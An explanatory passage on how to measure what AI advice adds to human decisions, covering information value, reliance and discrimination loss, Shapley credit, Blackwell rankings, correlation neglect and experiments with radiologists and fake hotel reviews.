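The decisions can come from a person, an AI or a team. In the running example, the AI's answer and confidence report have an ACIV of 84 − 72 = 12 points over the person's first judgements. To work out what those judgements add to the AI's answer and confidence, we need to know the AI's confidence on the agreed cases. Suppose it is high on 30 of them and low on the other 30, and 27 of the shared answers are right in each group. Someone who saw only the AI's answer and confidence would then always follow the AI, because even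 at low confidence it is right on 33 of 50 cases. They would score 76, so the person's first judgement adds 84 − 76 = 8 points, even though the person is less accurate than the AI.

A low ACIV can mean either that the signal has little value for the problem or that the decisions already contain its information. Checking the signal's information value distinguishes the two. Even in the second case, the person may not have looked at the signal. For example, a radiologist who never saw a model's risk score could have got the same information from the X-ray.

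The comparison also tests for private information. The 2024 workshop paper calculates how much a person's decisions add to all the recorded signals, R(D and V together) − R(V). If this is above zero, the person knew something missing from the records, like the physician who noticed that a patient looked exhausted.

### Belief loss and optimisation loss

R(D) also divides the gap between the benchmark and the person's actual score:

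R(all signals) − B = [R(all signals) − R(D)] + [R(D) − B]

R(all signals) − R(D) is the value of the information missing from the decisions. R(D) − B is the value lost because the person acted badly on information that is present in the decisions.

This division comes from Wu and colleagues' 2023 work on charts. They call R(D) the "calibrated behavioral score" and express both parts as fractions of the chart's information value, Δ:

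belief loss = (R(V) − R(D)) / Δ

optimisation loss = (R(D) − B) / Δ

The person who salts on the wrong nights has a belief loss of 0 and an optimisation loss of about 2.5. The names can mislead, because someone can have badly wrong beliefs and no belief loss, as long as they respond differently to charts that call for different decisions. Wu and colleagues count both failing to update beliefs properly and failing to act well on them as optimisation loss.

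They also warn that the division becomes unreliable when people have only a few options, because several different beliefs then lead to the same decision. Suppose someone reads every chart correctly but doubles the chance of frost. On the 3° chart, they think it is 9.6% when it is really 4.8%. Their estimate is above the break-even point of about 9%, so they salt on three of the four charts and score −6.87, which is 1.19 points short of the benchmark, or about half of the chart's value. The same mistake is classified differently depending on what the experimenter records. If the experimenter records only whether they salted, the rational agent can't tell their 3° nights from their 4° and 5° nights, and the whole shortfall counts as belief loss. If the experimenter asks for a probability and applies the same payoffs to it, the agent can halve each report and recover the benchmark, so the whole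 shortfall counts as optimisation loss.

The running example has this problem too. The person who follows the AI on 14 high-confidence and 14 low-confidence disagreements scores 74.8, and an agent who sees only their final answers can do no better than copy them. Before normalising, the person's whole shortfall of 9.2 points is therefore belief loss. The reliance framework divides the same 9.2 points into a reliance loss of 3.2 and a discrimination loss of 6.0, because it also uses the first judgement and the AI's answer, which show when the person followed the AI. A large belief loss in a study with yes-or-no answers is weak evidence that people failed to take in the information, since this person may have read every confidence report and trusted the AI anyway.

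### The value of a signal in a single case

ACIV averages over all cases, but a signal can be useless in most cases and very valuable in a few. Guo and colleagues therefore define an instance-level version, ILIV, for a particular reading of the signal.

In the parking lot example, someone without a chart never salts. On a night with the 5° chart, leaving the lot alone loses 15.9 points on average and salting it loses 8.4, so the chart is worth 7.5 points that night. The 4° chart is worth 1.6 points. The other two charts don't change the decision, so they are worth nothing. The average over the four charts is 2.27 points, which is the information value given earlier.

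The definition also covers a decision-maker who is misinformed. Let v be the true reading of the signal and v′ the reading that the agent believes:

r(v′ | v) = expected payoff, in cases where the reading is v, of the best decision for v′

ILIV(v′ | v) = r(v′ | v) − r(no reading | v)

If a printing error shows someone the 5° chart on a 2° night, they salt and lose 9.9 points on average. With no chart they would have lost 0.6, so the false reading is worth −9.3 points. A true reading can never have a negative value for a rational agent, and no false reading can be worth more than the true one. Guo and colleagues use these hypothetical readings to build explanations of AI predictions.

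In the full definition, the agent also sees the person's decisions in both terms, so ILIV measures what the reading adds to those decisions. For the person who scores 74.8, learning the first judgement, the AI's answer and its confidence would be worth 0.28 points per case on low-confidence disagreements (0.70 instead of 0.42), 0.18 on high-confidence ones (0.80 instead of 0.62), and nothing on agreed cases. Over the 20 cases of each kind, the gains are 5.6 and 3.6 points, which add up to the missing 9.2.

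### Why the values do not add up

In the running example, the first judgement is worth 22 points and the AI's answer 26, but together they are worth only 26. The confidence report is worth nothing by itself, since confidence in an answer that nobody has seen doesn't favour either answer. But adding it to the other two raises their joint value from 26 to 34.

Chen and Waggoner (2017), in *Informational Substitutes*, apply two terms from the economics of goods to signals. Two signals are substitutes if each is worth less once you have the other, and complements if each is worth more. For someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella, a barometer reading and a look at the clouds are probably substitutes. Temperature and dew point tend to be complements, because each alone is only loosely related to rain, but rain is likely when the two are close together.

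A coin flip can illustrate the extreme cases. Suppose you earn one point for guessing the flip correctly, so you average half a point without any signal. If two signals each reveal the flip, either is worth half a point, and the other then adds nothing. Now suppose the signals are two random bits, and the coin shows heads exactly when the bits differ (the exclusive-or function). Seeing one bit leaves the odds at 50–50, so each bit is worth nothing alone, but the pair reveals the flip. Guo and colleagues use this example in both their 2024 and 2025 papers to warn against dismissing a signal because it has no value of its own.

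Signals can interact even when their values add up exactly. Chen and Waggoner combine the two cases by letting the outcome consist of two coin flips, with a point for guessing each. Both signals reveal the first flip, and each also contains one of two bits whose exclusive-or gives the second. Either signal alone is worth half a point, and adding the other is worth another half, just as if the signals were unrelated, even though part of each signal is redundant given the other and the rest is useless without it.

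Amin and colleagues give an example in which a disease affects 0.1% of patients. A physician and an AI each detect 70% of the cases and raise a false alarm for 1% of healthy patients, and their errors are independent. Among a million patients, 1,000 are ill. The AI flags 700 of them along with 9,990 healthy people, so a patient flagged by the AI has a 6.5% chance of being ill. Both the physician and the AI flag about 490 of the ill patients and 100 of the healthy ones, so a patient flagged by both has an 83.1% chance of being ill.

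If treating a healthy patient is as bad as missing an ill one, a single flag never justifies treatment. So neither the physician's signal nor the AI's is worth anything alone, but together they produce 390 more correct decisions per million patients than treating nobody.

With a different payoff, the same two signals become substitutes. Suppose missing an ill patient loses 100 points and treating a healthy one loses 1. Treatment then makes sense above a 1% chance of illness, so one flag is enough to justify it. Compared with treating nobody, either signal alone saves about 60,000 points per million patients. Adding the other saves only about 11,100 more.

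*All Substitution Is Local* (Shah, Mandal and Azhar, 2026) proves that two signals can be substitutes only if at least one reading of either signal, seen alone, moves the decision-maker's belief across a point where the best decision changes. A signal that never changes the decision by itself has zero value alone, and its value alongside another signal can't be negative, so the other signal can't make it worth less. If a missed illness and an unnecessary treatment are equally bad, one flag leaves the chance of illness far below the 50% needed for treatment, so the flags can't be substitutes. If a missed illness is 100 times as bad, the threshold is about 1%, and one flag is enough to cross it.

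However, two signals aren't necessarily substitutes just because each crosses the threshold for changing the decision alone. They mainly substitute for each other when they help with the same choice. In one of Shah and colleagues' examples, either signal can change the decision alone, yet seeing one makes the other 2.25 times as valuable. One signal helps to decide whether to leave a safe option for a particular risky one, and the other bears on a different risky option.

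So we can't call two signals substitutes without knowing the decision. Chen and Waggoner looked for signals that are substitutes in every decision problem and found essentially only trivial cases.

An AI's accuracy when working alone is therefore a poor guide to its value as an adviser. Amin and colleagues prove that the value an AI adds to a person's information, divided by its value alone, can be any number from zero upwards. A newer model may score better on a benchmark because it has improved at things the physician already knows, in which case it would add almost nothing. Amin and colleagues' model of how human and AI information overlap describes when this happens.

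### Sharing out the joint value

Signals can be worth more or less in combination, so we need a way to decide how much credit each one should get. For the person in the earlier example, who scores 74.8, the table shows the best score a rational agent could reach from that person's final decisions plus each possible set of signals.

| Signals added to the final decisions | Best score | ACIV |
| --- | --- | --- |
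| None | 74.8 | 0 |
| First judgement | 74.8 | 0 |
| AI's answer | 76.0 | 1.2 |
| Confidence report | 74.8 | 0 |
| First judgement and AI's answer | 76.0 | 1.2 |
| AI's answer and confidence report | 78.4 | 3.6 |
| First judgement and confidence report | 80.4 | 5.6 |
| All three | 84.0 | 9.2 |

The confidence report is useful for this person when combined with the first judgement, although it shows no value when tested alone. With both signals, the agent can identify the 14 cases where the person switched to a low-confidence answer. Undoing those switches gains 5.6 points.

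Guo and colleagues share out the joint value with the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing the earnings of a group among its members. Add the signals one after another, record how much each raises the ACIV when it arrives, and average over every possible order:

Shapley value of a signal = average over all orders of [ACIV with the signal and those before it − ACIV with only those before it]

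Three signals can be added in six orders. The confidence report adds nothing in the two orders where it comes first, 5.6 points when it comes straight after the first judgement, 2.4 when it comes straight after the AI's answer, and 8.0 in the two orders where it comes last. Its Shapley value is the average over all six orders, 4.0. The first judgement gets 2.8 and the AI's answer 2.4, and the three shares add up to 9.2. By this measure, this person uses the confidence report least.

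The number of combinations doubles with every extra signal, so the 2025 paper also offers a greedy shortcut. At each step, the shortcut adds the signal that brings the largest gain and credits it with that gain. Here it gives the AI's answer 1.2, the confidence report 2.4 and the first judgement 5.6, which is a different ranking from the Shapley value's. Guo and colleagues say that the two methods rank signals the same way if the signals have diminishing returns. These signals don't, and the rankings can differ even for signals that do. Suppose one signal is worth 10 points, a second is an exact copy of it, and a third, unrelated signal is worth 7. The Shapley value gives 5 to each copy and ranks the unrelated signal first with 7. The shortcut gives 10 to one copy, 7 to the unrelated signal and 0 to the other copy.

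A Shapley value is a signal's fair share of the credit, which can differ from the gain from adding that signal now. It also depends on which signals the researcher lists. According to the workshop paper, the method covers interactions only between observed signals, so one bit of an exclusive-or pair would get no credit if nobody had recorded the other.

### When the payoff is disputed

All of these values require a payoff, and people may reasonably disagree about it. Guo and colleagues mention that doctors penalise a missed diagnosis differently for younger and older patients. One solution is to look for a signal that is better whatever the payoff. The statistician David Blackwell introduced this comparison in 1951:

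V₁ is Blackwell more informative than V₂ if R(V₁) ≥ R(V₂) for every payoff

Nobody can try out every payoff, but for yes-or-no outcomes there is a much smaller set that is enough. For information value, every payoff behaves like a weighted mixture of simple ones called V-shaped scoring rules. Each of these describes a choice between two actions with a single threshold, μ. Someone who believes that the outcome has probability p takes one action below the threshold and the other above it. For thresholds up to one half, their expected payoff is:

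½ + ½ × |p − μ| / (1 − μ)

Plotted against p, this is a V with its lowest point at μ, where a decision-maker would have the most trouble choosing. Thresholds above one half work in the same way with the two outcomes swapped. The parking-lot problem is a V-shaped rule in different units, with a threshold of 1/11. (The 2025 paper comments that a larger μ makes people favour the positive decision more. It is the other way round, since a higher threshold demands stronger evidence.)

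The test is then to calculate R for both signals at every threshold between 0 and 1. If V₁ never does worse, it is more informative for every payoff. Guo and colleagues ran this test on five image models that predict heart problems from chest X-rays, with thresholds in steps of 0.01. VisionTransformer came out ahead of the others throughout, and Inception v3 came last. But VisionTransformer's lead under squared error was slight, so a ranking like this could be sensitive to sampling error.

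Many pairs of signals can't be ranked. Suppose that 50 of 100 patients are ill. Test X flags all 50 ill patients and 25 healthy ones. Test Y flags 25 of the ill patients and nobody else. If the penalty is 4 points for a missed illness and 1 for an unnecessary treatment, treatment is worthwhile above a 20% chance of illness. A doctor with test X treats the flagged patients and loses 25 points. With test Y, even an unflagged patient has a one-in-three chance of being ill, so the doctor treats everybody and loses 50, the same as without a test. If we swap the two penalties, the threshold becomes 80%, and the doctor loses 25 points with test Y, while test X is worthless. Comparing the signals across thresholds still shows where each is better. If everyone in a dispute has a threshold below one half, they can agree on test X without agreeing on the payoff.

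A Blackwell ranking also does not show how much a signal adds to other signals. Suppose an AI always repeats the physician's reading, which is right 80% of the time for ill and healthy patients alike. A blood test is right 60% of the time, and its errors are independent of the physician's. The AI is Blackwell more informative than the blood test, but it adds nothing to what the physician knows, while the blood test would change some close decisions.

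Brooks, Frankel and Kamenica (2024), in *Comparisons of Signals*, identify when one signal is more valuable than another for any payoff and any other signals a person has. Every reading of the better signal must either reveal the outcome or contain everything the other signal would have shown. Two AI models trained on different data would rarely meet this condition. Guo and colleagues use a weaker condition by running the threshold test on ACIV, which compares what two signals add to one particular agent's decisions. The result need not hold for other agents.

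## When does informative AI advice make decisions worse?

AI advice can't make a rational decision-maker worse off on average, but real people can do worse with it, sometimes even when the AI is more accurate than they are. Amin and colleagues work out when this happens to people who treat the AI's opinion as independent of their own, although both opinions are partly based on the same evidence. They measure losses instead of points, so lower numbers are better.

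### The value of advice minus the cost of misusing it

Amin and colleagues prove the following identity for squared loss and a wider family of losses that includes log loss:

gain from AI access = marginal value of the AI's signal − misuse penalty

The gain is the person's loss when deciding alone minus their loss with the AI. The marginal value is like the ACIV of the AI's signal, but measured over the person's signal instead of their decisions. The penalty is the average squared distance between the person's estimate and the rational agent's.

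The proof for squared loss is short. Let Y be the outcome, H the human's signal and A the AI's. Let m be the average of Y given H and A, which is the rational agent's estimate, and let d be the person's actual estimate. Then:

(Y − d)² = (Y − m)² + (m − d)² + 2(Y − m)(m − d)

For any given H and A, m − d is a fixed number and Y − m averages to zero, so the last term averages to zero as well. This leaves:

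loss with the AI = lowest possible loss with both signals + average of (m − d)²

By definition, the human's loss when deciding alone equals the lowest possible loss with both signals plus the marginal value of the AI's signal. Subtracting one equation from the other gives the theorem.

The same calculation works in points if the penalty is R − B. In the running example, the human alone scores 72, and the AI's answer and confidence report could add 12. The person who follows the AI on 14 high-confidence and 14 low-confidence disagreements loses 9.2 of those points to misuse and scores 74.8, a gain of 2.8. Someone who followed the AI on all 20 low-confidence disagreements and none of the high-confidence ones would lose 20 points to misuse and score 64, which is 8 points lower than without the AI.

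"Human alone" in the theorem means someone who uses their own signal optimally, which real people may not do. Suppose a doctor's loss would be 0.50 with optimal use of their own signal, but is 0.56 in practice and 0.53 with AI advice. Compared with the theorem's baseline of 0.50, the AI advice makes the loss 0.03 worse, but an experiment that compared the doctor with and without the AI would find an improvement of 0.03.

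Amin and colleagues also don't divide the penalty into reliance loss and discrimination loss. Someone who always gives the AI slightly too much weight can therefore have the same penalty as someone who gives it the right weight on average but relies on it in the wrong cases.

### Shared evidence

To find out when the penalty exceeds the marginal value, Amin and colleagues model how the two signals are related. They assume a large pool of cues about the outcome. Each cue is the true value plus independent noise, and all cues are equally noisy. The person and the AI each average the cues they have, and they may have some cues in common.

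The precision of a signal is one divided by the variance of its noise, so it is proportional to the number of cues. Write τₕ for the human's precision, τₐ for the AI's and τ₀ for the precision of the prior. The overlap λ is the share of the AI's cues that the human already has:

λ = cues that both have / all of the AI's cues

In terms of observable quantities, λ is the slope we would get by regressing the AI's errors on the human's errors.

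A rational agent removes the part of the AI's signal that the human's signal predicts. The remainder, rescaled, is what Amin and colleagues call the innovation signal:

innovation signal = (A − λH) / (1 − λ)

precision of the innovation signal = (1 − λ)² / (1/τₐ − λ²/τₕ)

The noise in the AI's advice is independent of the noise in H, so the advice's precision can be added to τ₀ and τₕ. The lowest loss is 1/(τ₀ + τₕ) for the human alone and one divided by the sum of all three precisions with the AI.

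Now suppose that the person has correlation neglect. They know how precise each signal is but treat the two as independent evidence, like someone who hears a rumour from two friends and doesn't realise that both read it in the same newspaper. Their estimate weights the prior, H and A by their precisions and divides by the total, T = τ₀ + τₕ + τₐ. If the signals really were independent, the expected loss would be 1/T. The errors they share add a second term:

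loss under correlation neglect = 1/T + 2λτₐ/T²

Let the prior and human precision both be 1, and suppose the human has 100 cues. The AI has 50 cues in case 1 and 100 in case 2. In both cases, the human also has 40 of the AI's cues.

| | Case 1 | Case 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI precision | 0.5 | 1 |
| Overlap | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Precision of the innovation signal | 0.029 | 0.429 |
| Expected loss, human alone | 0.500 | 0.500 |
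| Expected loss, best use of both signals | 0.493 | 0.412 |
| Expected loss, correlation neglect | 0.528 | 0.422 |
| Marginal value of the AI's signal | 0.007 | 0.088 |
| Misuse penalty | 0.035 | 0.010 |
| Gain from AI access | −0.028 | +0.078 |

In case 1, the best weight on the AI's signal is about 0.07, but the person gives it 0.20. In case 2, the best weight is 0.29 and the person gives it 0.33, so the same mistake adds much less to the expected loss. The person in case 1 is also overconfident, since they believe their expected loss has fallen to 0.400.

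Someone with correlation neglect can even change their estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose the prior mean is 0 and the human's signal in case 1 is 2, so their estimate alone is 1. They should then expect the AI's reading to be 1.8, because it is based mostly on the same cues. If the reading is 1.2, it is lower than expected, and the best estimate falls to 0.96. But the person sees that 1.2 is above their own estimate and raises their estimate to 1.04.

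(The "best use" row assumes that the person knows only the average of their own cues. If they remembered each cue and could see which 40 the AI had also used, they could isolate its 10 new cues. These have a precision of 0.1, and the lowest loss in case 1 would be 0.476.)

### The condition for harm

AI access does harm when the loss under correlation neglect is higher than the loss of the human alone. With S = τ₀ + τₕ and T = S + τₐ, this means:

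1/T + 2λτₐ/T² > 1/S

Multiplying by S × T² gives:

S × T + 2λτₐS > T²

Replacing T with S + τₐ, cancelling S² and dividing by τₐ gives:

S + 2λS > 2S + τₐ

which simplifies to:

τₐ < (2λ − 1)(τ₀ + τₕ)

Amin and colleagues call the right-hand side the augmentation threshold. In case 1 it is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, and the AI's precision of 0.5 is well below it. In case 2 it is negative, so no AI could do harm. At an overlap of 0.8 and an AI precision of exactly 1.2, the loss under correlation neglect is 0.3125 + 0.1875 = 0.500, the same as for the human alone, as expected at the threshold.

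So even a weak AI helps if the person already knows less than half of its cues. If they know more than half, a weak AI does harm because it adds little new information and the person counts the shared cues twice. At an overlap of 0.8, an AI with a precision between 1 and 1.2 is more accurate than the person alone, but its advice still makes their decisions worse.

Harm is only one of the comparisons that matter, because a sufficiently good AI may do better without the person. Amin and colleagues find three patterns, which depend on the overlap. With prior and human precision both 1, examples of them are:

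| Overlap | Who has the lowest loss as the AI's precision rises |
| --- | --- |
| 0.4 (low) | The person with the AI up to 1.71, then the AI alone |
| 0.6 (middle) | The person alone up to 0.40, the person with the AI up to 1.21, then the AI alone |
| 0.8 (high) | The person alone up to 1, then the AI alone |

The middle pattern begins at an overlap of ½ and the high one at ½ + τₕ / (2(τ₀ + τₕ)), which is 0.75 here. Above that overlap, no level of AI precision lets a person with correlation neglect beat both the unaided person and the AI. For a rational agent, the combination would be best in every row.

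### Does overlap stay the same as AI improves?

Amin and colleagues read these tables from left to right as a forecast of what happens as AI improves. This reading requires overlap to stay roughly constant, and they argue that it does within a given domain. Suppose the AI draws its cues at random from a fixed pool of 100 that it can access, and the person knows 60 of them. If the AI has 50 cues, the person will know about 30 of them, and if it has 80, the person will know about 48. The overlap is about 0.6 in both cases.

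This seems too optimistic, because AI systems don't learn at random. If the best-documented facts are both the easiest for an AI to learn and the ones experts know, its first 50 cues might include 45 that the person has. The overlap would start at 0.9 and fall to 0.6 only once the AI had learned the whole pool. Overlap also differs between people in the same domain. For a trainee who knows 20 of the 100 accessible cues, it is 0.2.

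Amin and colleagues acknowledge that overlap changes if the pool grows or if people shift their attention. But AI systems often improve because they get access to new kinds of data. If the AI in the example gained 100 cues that the person lacks, the overlap at full access would fall from 0.6 to 0.3. If the AI instead gained 40 cues that only the person had, for instance by reading a doctor's notes, the overlap would rise to 0.71.

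A fixed pool also weakens Amin and colleagues' conclusion that the AI alone must eventually do best if people don't learn to use it better. Suppose the person has 100 cues, 60 from the AI's pool and 40 that it can't access. Even after learning its entire pool, the AI has a precision of only 1, below the 1.21 it needs at an overlap of 0.6. The person with the AI would still do best, despite their correlation neglect. To become more precise, the AI needs new cues, and then the overlap may no longer be 0.6. Amin and colleagues leave measuring overlap in real domains to future work, so for now the thresholds are more useful for explaining how harm can arise than for predicting where it will.

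### Radiologists and chest X-rays

The best-developed evidence of this kind of mistake in professionals comes from radiology. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 radiologists estimate the probability of various findings on chest X-rays. The radiologists saw the X-ray alone, with an AI's probabilities, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. The AI had learned from 224,316 X-rays but had no access to clinical histories. (The paper first appeared in 2023; these results are from the August 2026 version.)

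The experiment had three designs. In the first, 159 radiologists read different patients in each of the four conditions. In the second, 33 radiologists read the same 60 patients in every condition, with at least two weeks between readings of the same patient. In the third, 35 radiologists read 50 patients first without the AI and then with it. The last two designs show how the same radiologist's judgement of the same X-ray changes with AI advice.

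Most of these findings have no definitive test, so five chest specialists read every case with its clinical history. A finding counted as present if the average of their probability estimates was above 50%. The main results cover two broad findings, airspace opacity and cardiomediastinal abnormality.

The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, was 0.85. An optimal combination of the AI's probability and a radiologist's unaided report had an AUC of 0.88, so using both could improve on the AI alone. Seeing the AI's probability moved radiologists' reports 18.3% closer to it, but on average their accuracy did not significantly improve. Clinical history, by contrast, brought their reports 4.0% closer to the specialists' standard.

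The average effect is small because gains and losses roughly cancel out. AI advice improved decisions when the AI was confident that a finding was absent and worsened them when the AI was uncertain. It also helped radiologists who were uncertain on their own and harmed the decisions of those who had been confident that nothing was there. A rational agent who understood the AI would have avoided these losses, so they must come from misuse of the advice.

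### Two mistakes in using the AI

To identify the misuse, Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists with a Bayesian who sees the same information. They couldn't observe what a radiologist had noticed in an X-ray, so they used the radiologist's unaided reports as a stand-in. A machine-learning classifier then estimated how likely each finding was, given those reports and the AI's probabilities. This method misses anything a radiologist noticed that didn't affect their unaided reports.

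They then fitted this equation to the reports that radiologists gave with AI advice:

log odds reported = b × log likelihood ratio of the AI's signal + d × log odds from the radiologist's own signal

The likelihood ratio is how much more often the AI gives this reading when the finding is present than when it is absent. For a Bayesian, b and d are both 1, and the likelihood ratio takes into account what the radiologist already saw.

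The radiologists departed from this in two ways. They gave the AI's signal less weight than their own (b < d), which is called automation neglect. They also calculated the AI's likelihood ratio as if its reading were independent of their own. This is signal dependence neglect, a more general version of correlation neglect. The best-fitting model included both mistakes, with b = 0.26 and d = 0.88. Its misfit statistic was 3.25, compared with 32.22 and 29.27 for the two models in which radiologists allowed for the dependence.

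In an invented example of how the two mistakes combine, a radiologist's own reading suggests a 20% chance of disease, or odds of 0.25. Taken by itself, the AI's reading is four times as common in ill patients as in healthy ones. But among patients whose X-rays looked like this to the radiologist, it is only 0.8 times as common in ill patients. The Bayesian therefore lowers the estimate to 17%. Someone who treated the AI's reading as independent of their own and weighted it fully would raise the estimate to 50%. With the estimated weights, the radiologist raises it to 30%. Underweighting the AI makes the error smaller, but the estimate still moves in the wrong direction.

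Agarwal and colleagues sorted the assessments by how the update that assumes independence compares with the correct update. The effects below are changes in the distance between a radiologist's report and the specialists' standard, so negative numbers are improvements.

| Update that assumes independence | Share of assessments | Observed effect of AI advice | Effect for a Bayesian |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
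| Right direction, not too large | 25.1% | −0.095 | −0.208 |
| Right direction, too large | 52.4% | +0.032 | −0.010 |
| Wrong direction | 22.5% | +0.042 | −0.085 |

Weighted by their shares, the observed effects average +0.002 and the Bayesian ones −0.077. Under Amin and colleagues' theorem, a penalty of about 0.079 offset a potential gain of about 0.077. The theorem applies only roughly here, because it isn't about absolute distances. Some of the Bayesian gain probably also comes from correcting the radiologists' own reports, since the classifier learned how those reports relate to the specialists' standard, and that correction would be possible without any AI.

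Underweighting the AI may have protected the radiologists from their other mistake. If the person in case 1 gave the AI only 26% of the weight they think it deserves, their loss would be 0.494 instead of 0.528. This is slightly better than working alone and almost as good as the best possible use of the AI. Persuading that person to trust the AI more, without teaching them about the shared evidence, would make their decisions worse.

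The radiologists might have made these mistakes because they didn't know how the AI's errors were related to their own. Their training covered the AI's accuracy and showed its output on 50 example patients, but it's hard to learn from that how two signals depend on each other. Agarwal and colleagues don't take a position on whether the radiologists reasoned badly or reasoned well from wrong beliefs about the AI. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), a separate experiment on how people update their beliefs after AI recommendations, also found automation neglect.

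The specialists' standard is another weak point because it is an expert consensus and could be wrong. Agarwal and colleagues found similar patterns of help and harm with several other standards, but the AI's lead over the radiologists was less stable. The AI was more accurate than 78% of radiologists when judged by the specialists' standard, but only 43% when judged by the other participants' readings with clinical history.

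Agarwal and colleagues also calculated who should handle each case, given the AI's probability, the cost of a missed finding and about $10 per case for a radiologist's time. For airspace opacity, if a missed finding is costly enough, radiologists should be involved in 51% of cases, and in most of those they should decide without seeing the AI's probability. A Bayesian radiologist would always want to see the probability, so withholding informative advice can be the right policy, but only while people misuse it.

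### When the decision-maker doesn't know how good the AI is

Even someone who reasons perfectly may be unable to benefit from an AI if they don't know the joint distribution of their own forecasts, the AI's forecasts and the truth. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) studies a forecaster who knows how accurate their own forecasts are and how closely the AI's forecasts follow them, but not how closely the AI's forecasts follow the truth. This is realistic for a scientist who uses a language model to predict experiments, because they can easily collect thousands of its forecasts but have to run the experiments to check them.

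The forecaster has a range of possibilities in mind and wants a rule that never does worse than their own forecast anywhere in that range and does better somewhere. Let F be their own forecast and r the part of the AI's signal A that F doesn't predict. They could forecast F + b × r for some small weight b. Because r is uncorrelated with F, the effect on the expected squared error is:

change in loss = b² × Var(r) − 2b × Cov(r, Y)

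A small positive b helps if Cov(r, Y) is positive. For a forecaster who makes the best use of their own signal, Cov(r, Y) equals Cov(A, Y) − Cov(A, F). A positive weight on the AI is therefore sure to help only if the AI covaries more with the truth than with the forecaster everywhere in the range.

In both cases above, Cov(A, Y) is 1. The person's best forecast without the AI is half their signal, so Cov(A, F) is 0.9 in case 1 and 0.7 in case 2. If they knew the joint distribution, they could gain from the AI in either case. If they knew only that Cov(A, Y) was at least 0.8, they could safely use the AI in case 2 but not in case 1, where r might have the wrong sign. High overlap therefore hurts even a careful reasoner, because it leaves less room for error about the AI.

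Byun and Wilder state the condition in terms of errors. If the AI's errors are uncorrelated or negatively correlated with the person's throughout the range, the person needs to know only that the AI's covariance with the truth exceeds some positive number. If the errors are positively correlated, the AI has to be better, or the person worse, in proportion to the correlation. The person can't observe this correlation without knowing the truth. When the AI agrees with them, it may be because both are close to the truth or because both make the same mistakes, so assuming that their errors are unrelated already assumes a lot about the AI's accuracy.

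In data from forecasting and social science, Byun and Wilder found that the errors of humans and language models were positively correlated, which is the difficult case. Asking the models to focus on factors that others may have missed reduced the correlation but didn't consistently remove it.

People often act sensibly without a guarantee. If the person in case 1 thought that Cov(A, Y) was equally likely to be 0.85 or 1.05, they would expect a small gain from using the AI, although they couldn't rule out a loss. But someone who wants to avoid any risk of harm may reasonably ignore an AI whose accuracy nobody has measured. Under the split from the 2024 reliance framework, this choice would still count as reliance loss. In the running example, a person who never followed the AI would have a reliance loss of 12 points, the largest possible.

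## Which loss was larger in the experiments that have been reanalysed?

In their 2024 paper on reliance, Guo and colleagues separated the two losses in data from three earlier experiments, which had tested AI advice on fake hotel reviews, law-school admission questions and predictions of re-arrest. On the admission questions, discrimination loss was much larger than reliance loss. On the hotel reviews, reliance loss was probably larger, because people too often ignored an AI that was much better than they were. For re-arrest, Guo and colleagues compare two ways of presenting the advice and don't say which loss was larger overall.

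The same researchers later measured information values in two more datasets, on deepfake videos and chest X-rays, but did not separate reliance loss from information loss. All the AI systems in these five datasets predate 2025. They produced a label, a probability or a risk score, and users could not ask them follow-up questions, so the losses may differ in size with newer systems.

### Two weak points in the estimates

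To calculate the rational benchmark, R, we need to know how likely the AI and the human are to be right for each combination of signals. This is easy in the running example, which has only a few kinds of case. In the real experiments, the signals include the full text of a review or question, and each text comes with only one correct answer. For their main results, Guo and colleagues treat the recorded cases as the whole joint distribution, so an agent who knows this distribution knows the answer to every case. They acknowledge that this overfits and call the result an upper bound on R.

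The upper bound reintroduces hindsight because it assumes the agent picks the right answer in every disagreement. In the running example, the agent would be right in all 40 disagreements, which would raise R from 84 to 94. For the person who follows the AI on 14 disagreements of each kind, the reliance loss would rise from 3.2 points to 6.0 and the discrimination loss from 6.0 to 13.2. The 10 points of information loss on the disagreements would then look recoverable.

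As a check, Guo and colleagues calculate a lower bound. They group similar cases into clusters, let the agent see only which cluster a case belongs to, and test the result on held-out data. They report that all of their conclusions still hold.

The other weak point is the human's first judgement, which the reliance level depends on. In the experiments on hotel reviews and admission questions, people with AI advice saw it from the start, so they never gave a first judgement. Guo and colleagues model this judgement as a random draw from the answers people give to the same case. In these experiments, those answers presumably came from the separate groups who worked without the AI.

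Another person's unaided answer is a poor substitute for the participant's own when measuring reliance. Suppose that 70% of unaided people give the same answer as the AI to some question. When the randomly drawn answer differs from the AI's, a participant who ignores the AI completely will still have a 70% chance of matching it, and will then seem to have followed it. Their measured reliance will be 70%, although their true reliance is 0%.

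### Fake hotel reviews

In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, Lai and Tan (2018) asked people to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. The AI, a linear classifier, was right 87% of the time. Each condition had 80 participants, who judged 20 reviews each.

| What participants saw with the review | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 51.1% |
| The AI's answer | 61.9% |
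| The AI's answer and two similar reviews, one genuine and one fake | 69.7% |
| The AI's answer and a heatmap of the most important words | 72.5% |
| The AI's answer and a statement that it is about 87% accurate | 74.6% |

Lai and Tan concluded that people do better when they see the AI's answer, and better still when they also see an explanation or a statement of the AI's accuracy. The heatmap explanation worked about as well as the accuracy statement.

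Guo and colleagues consider this experiment a poor test of complementary performance because people had little to add to the AI. If people did as well on the AI's errors as on the other reviews, even someone who always knew whether to trust the AI or the human would score only about 94%.

The published figures allow a rough estimate of the two losses for the heatmap group. These participants gave the AI's answer 78.7% of the time. If their unaided errors were independent of the AI's, they would have agreed with it on about 51% of reviews anyway. If they also kept their own answer whenever the AI agreed with it, they must have followed the AI on about 57% of the reviews where it disagreed.

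An agent who could never tell when the AI was wrong would score 87.0 by always following it, and about 71.5 if forced to follow it on only 57% of disagreements. The participants scored 72.5, so nearly all of their loss would be reliance loss. An agent who could always tell would score 93.6, or 79.0 if forced to follow the AI at the same rate. The reliance loss would then be 14.6 points and the discrimination loss 6.5. Reliance loss is larger in both cases because people followed the AI too rarely.

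Guo and colleagues also compared the heatmap with the accuracy statement. Reliance loss was similar for both, but discrimination loss was smaller with the accuracy statement, and the lower bound showed the same pattern. They suggest that people learned something from the statement about how the AI's answers relate to the truth.

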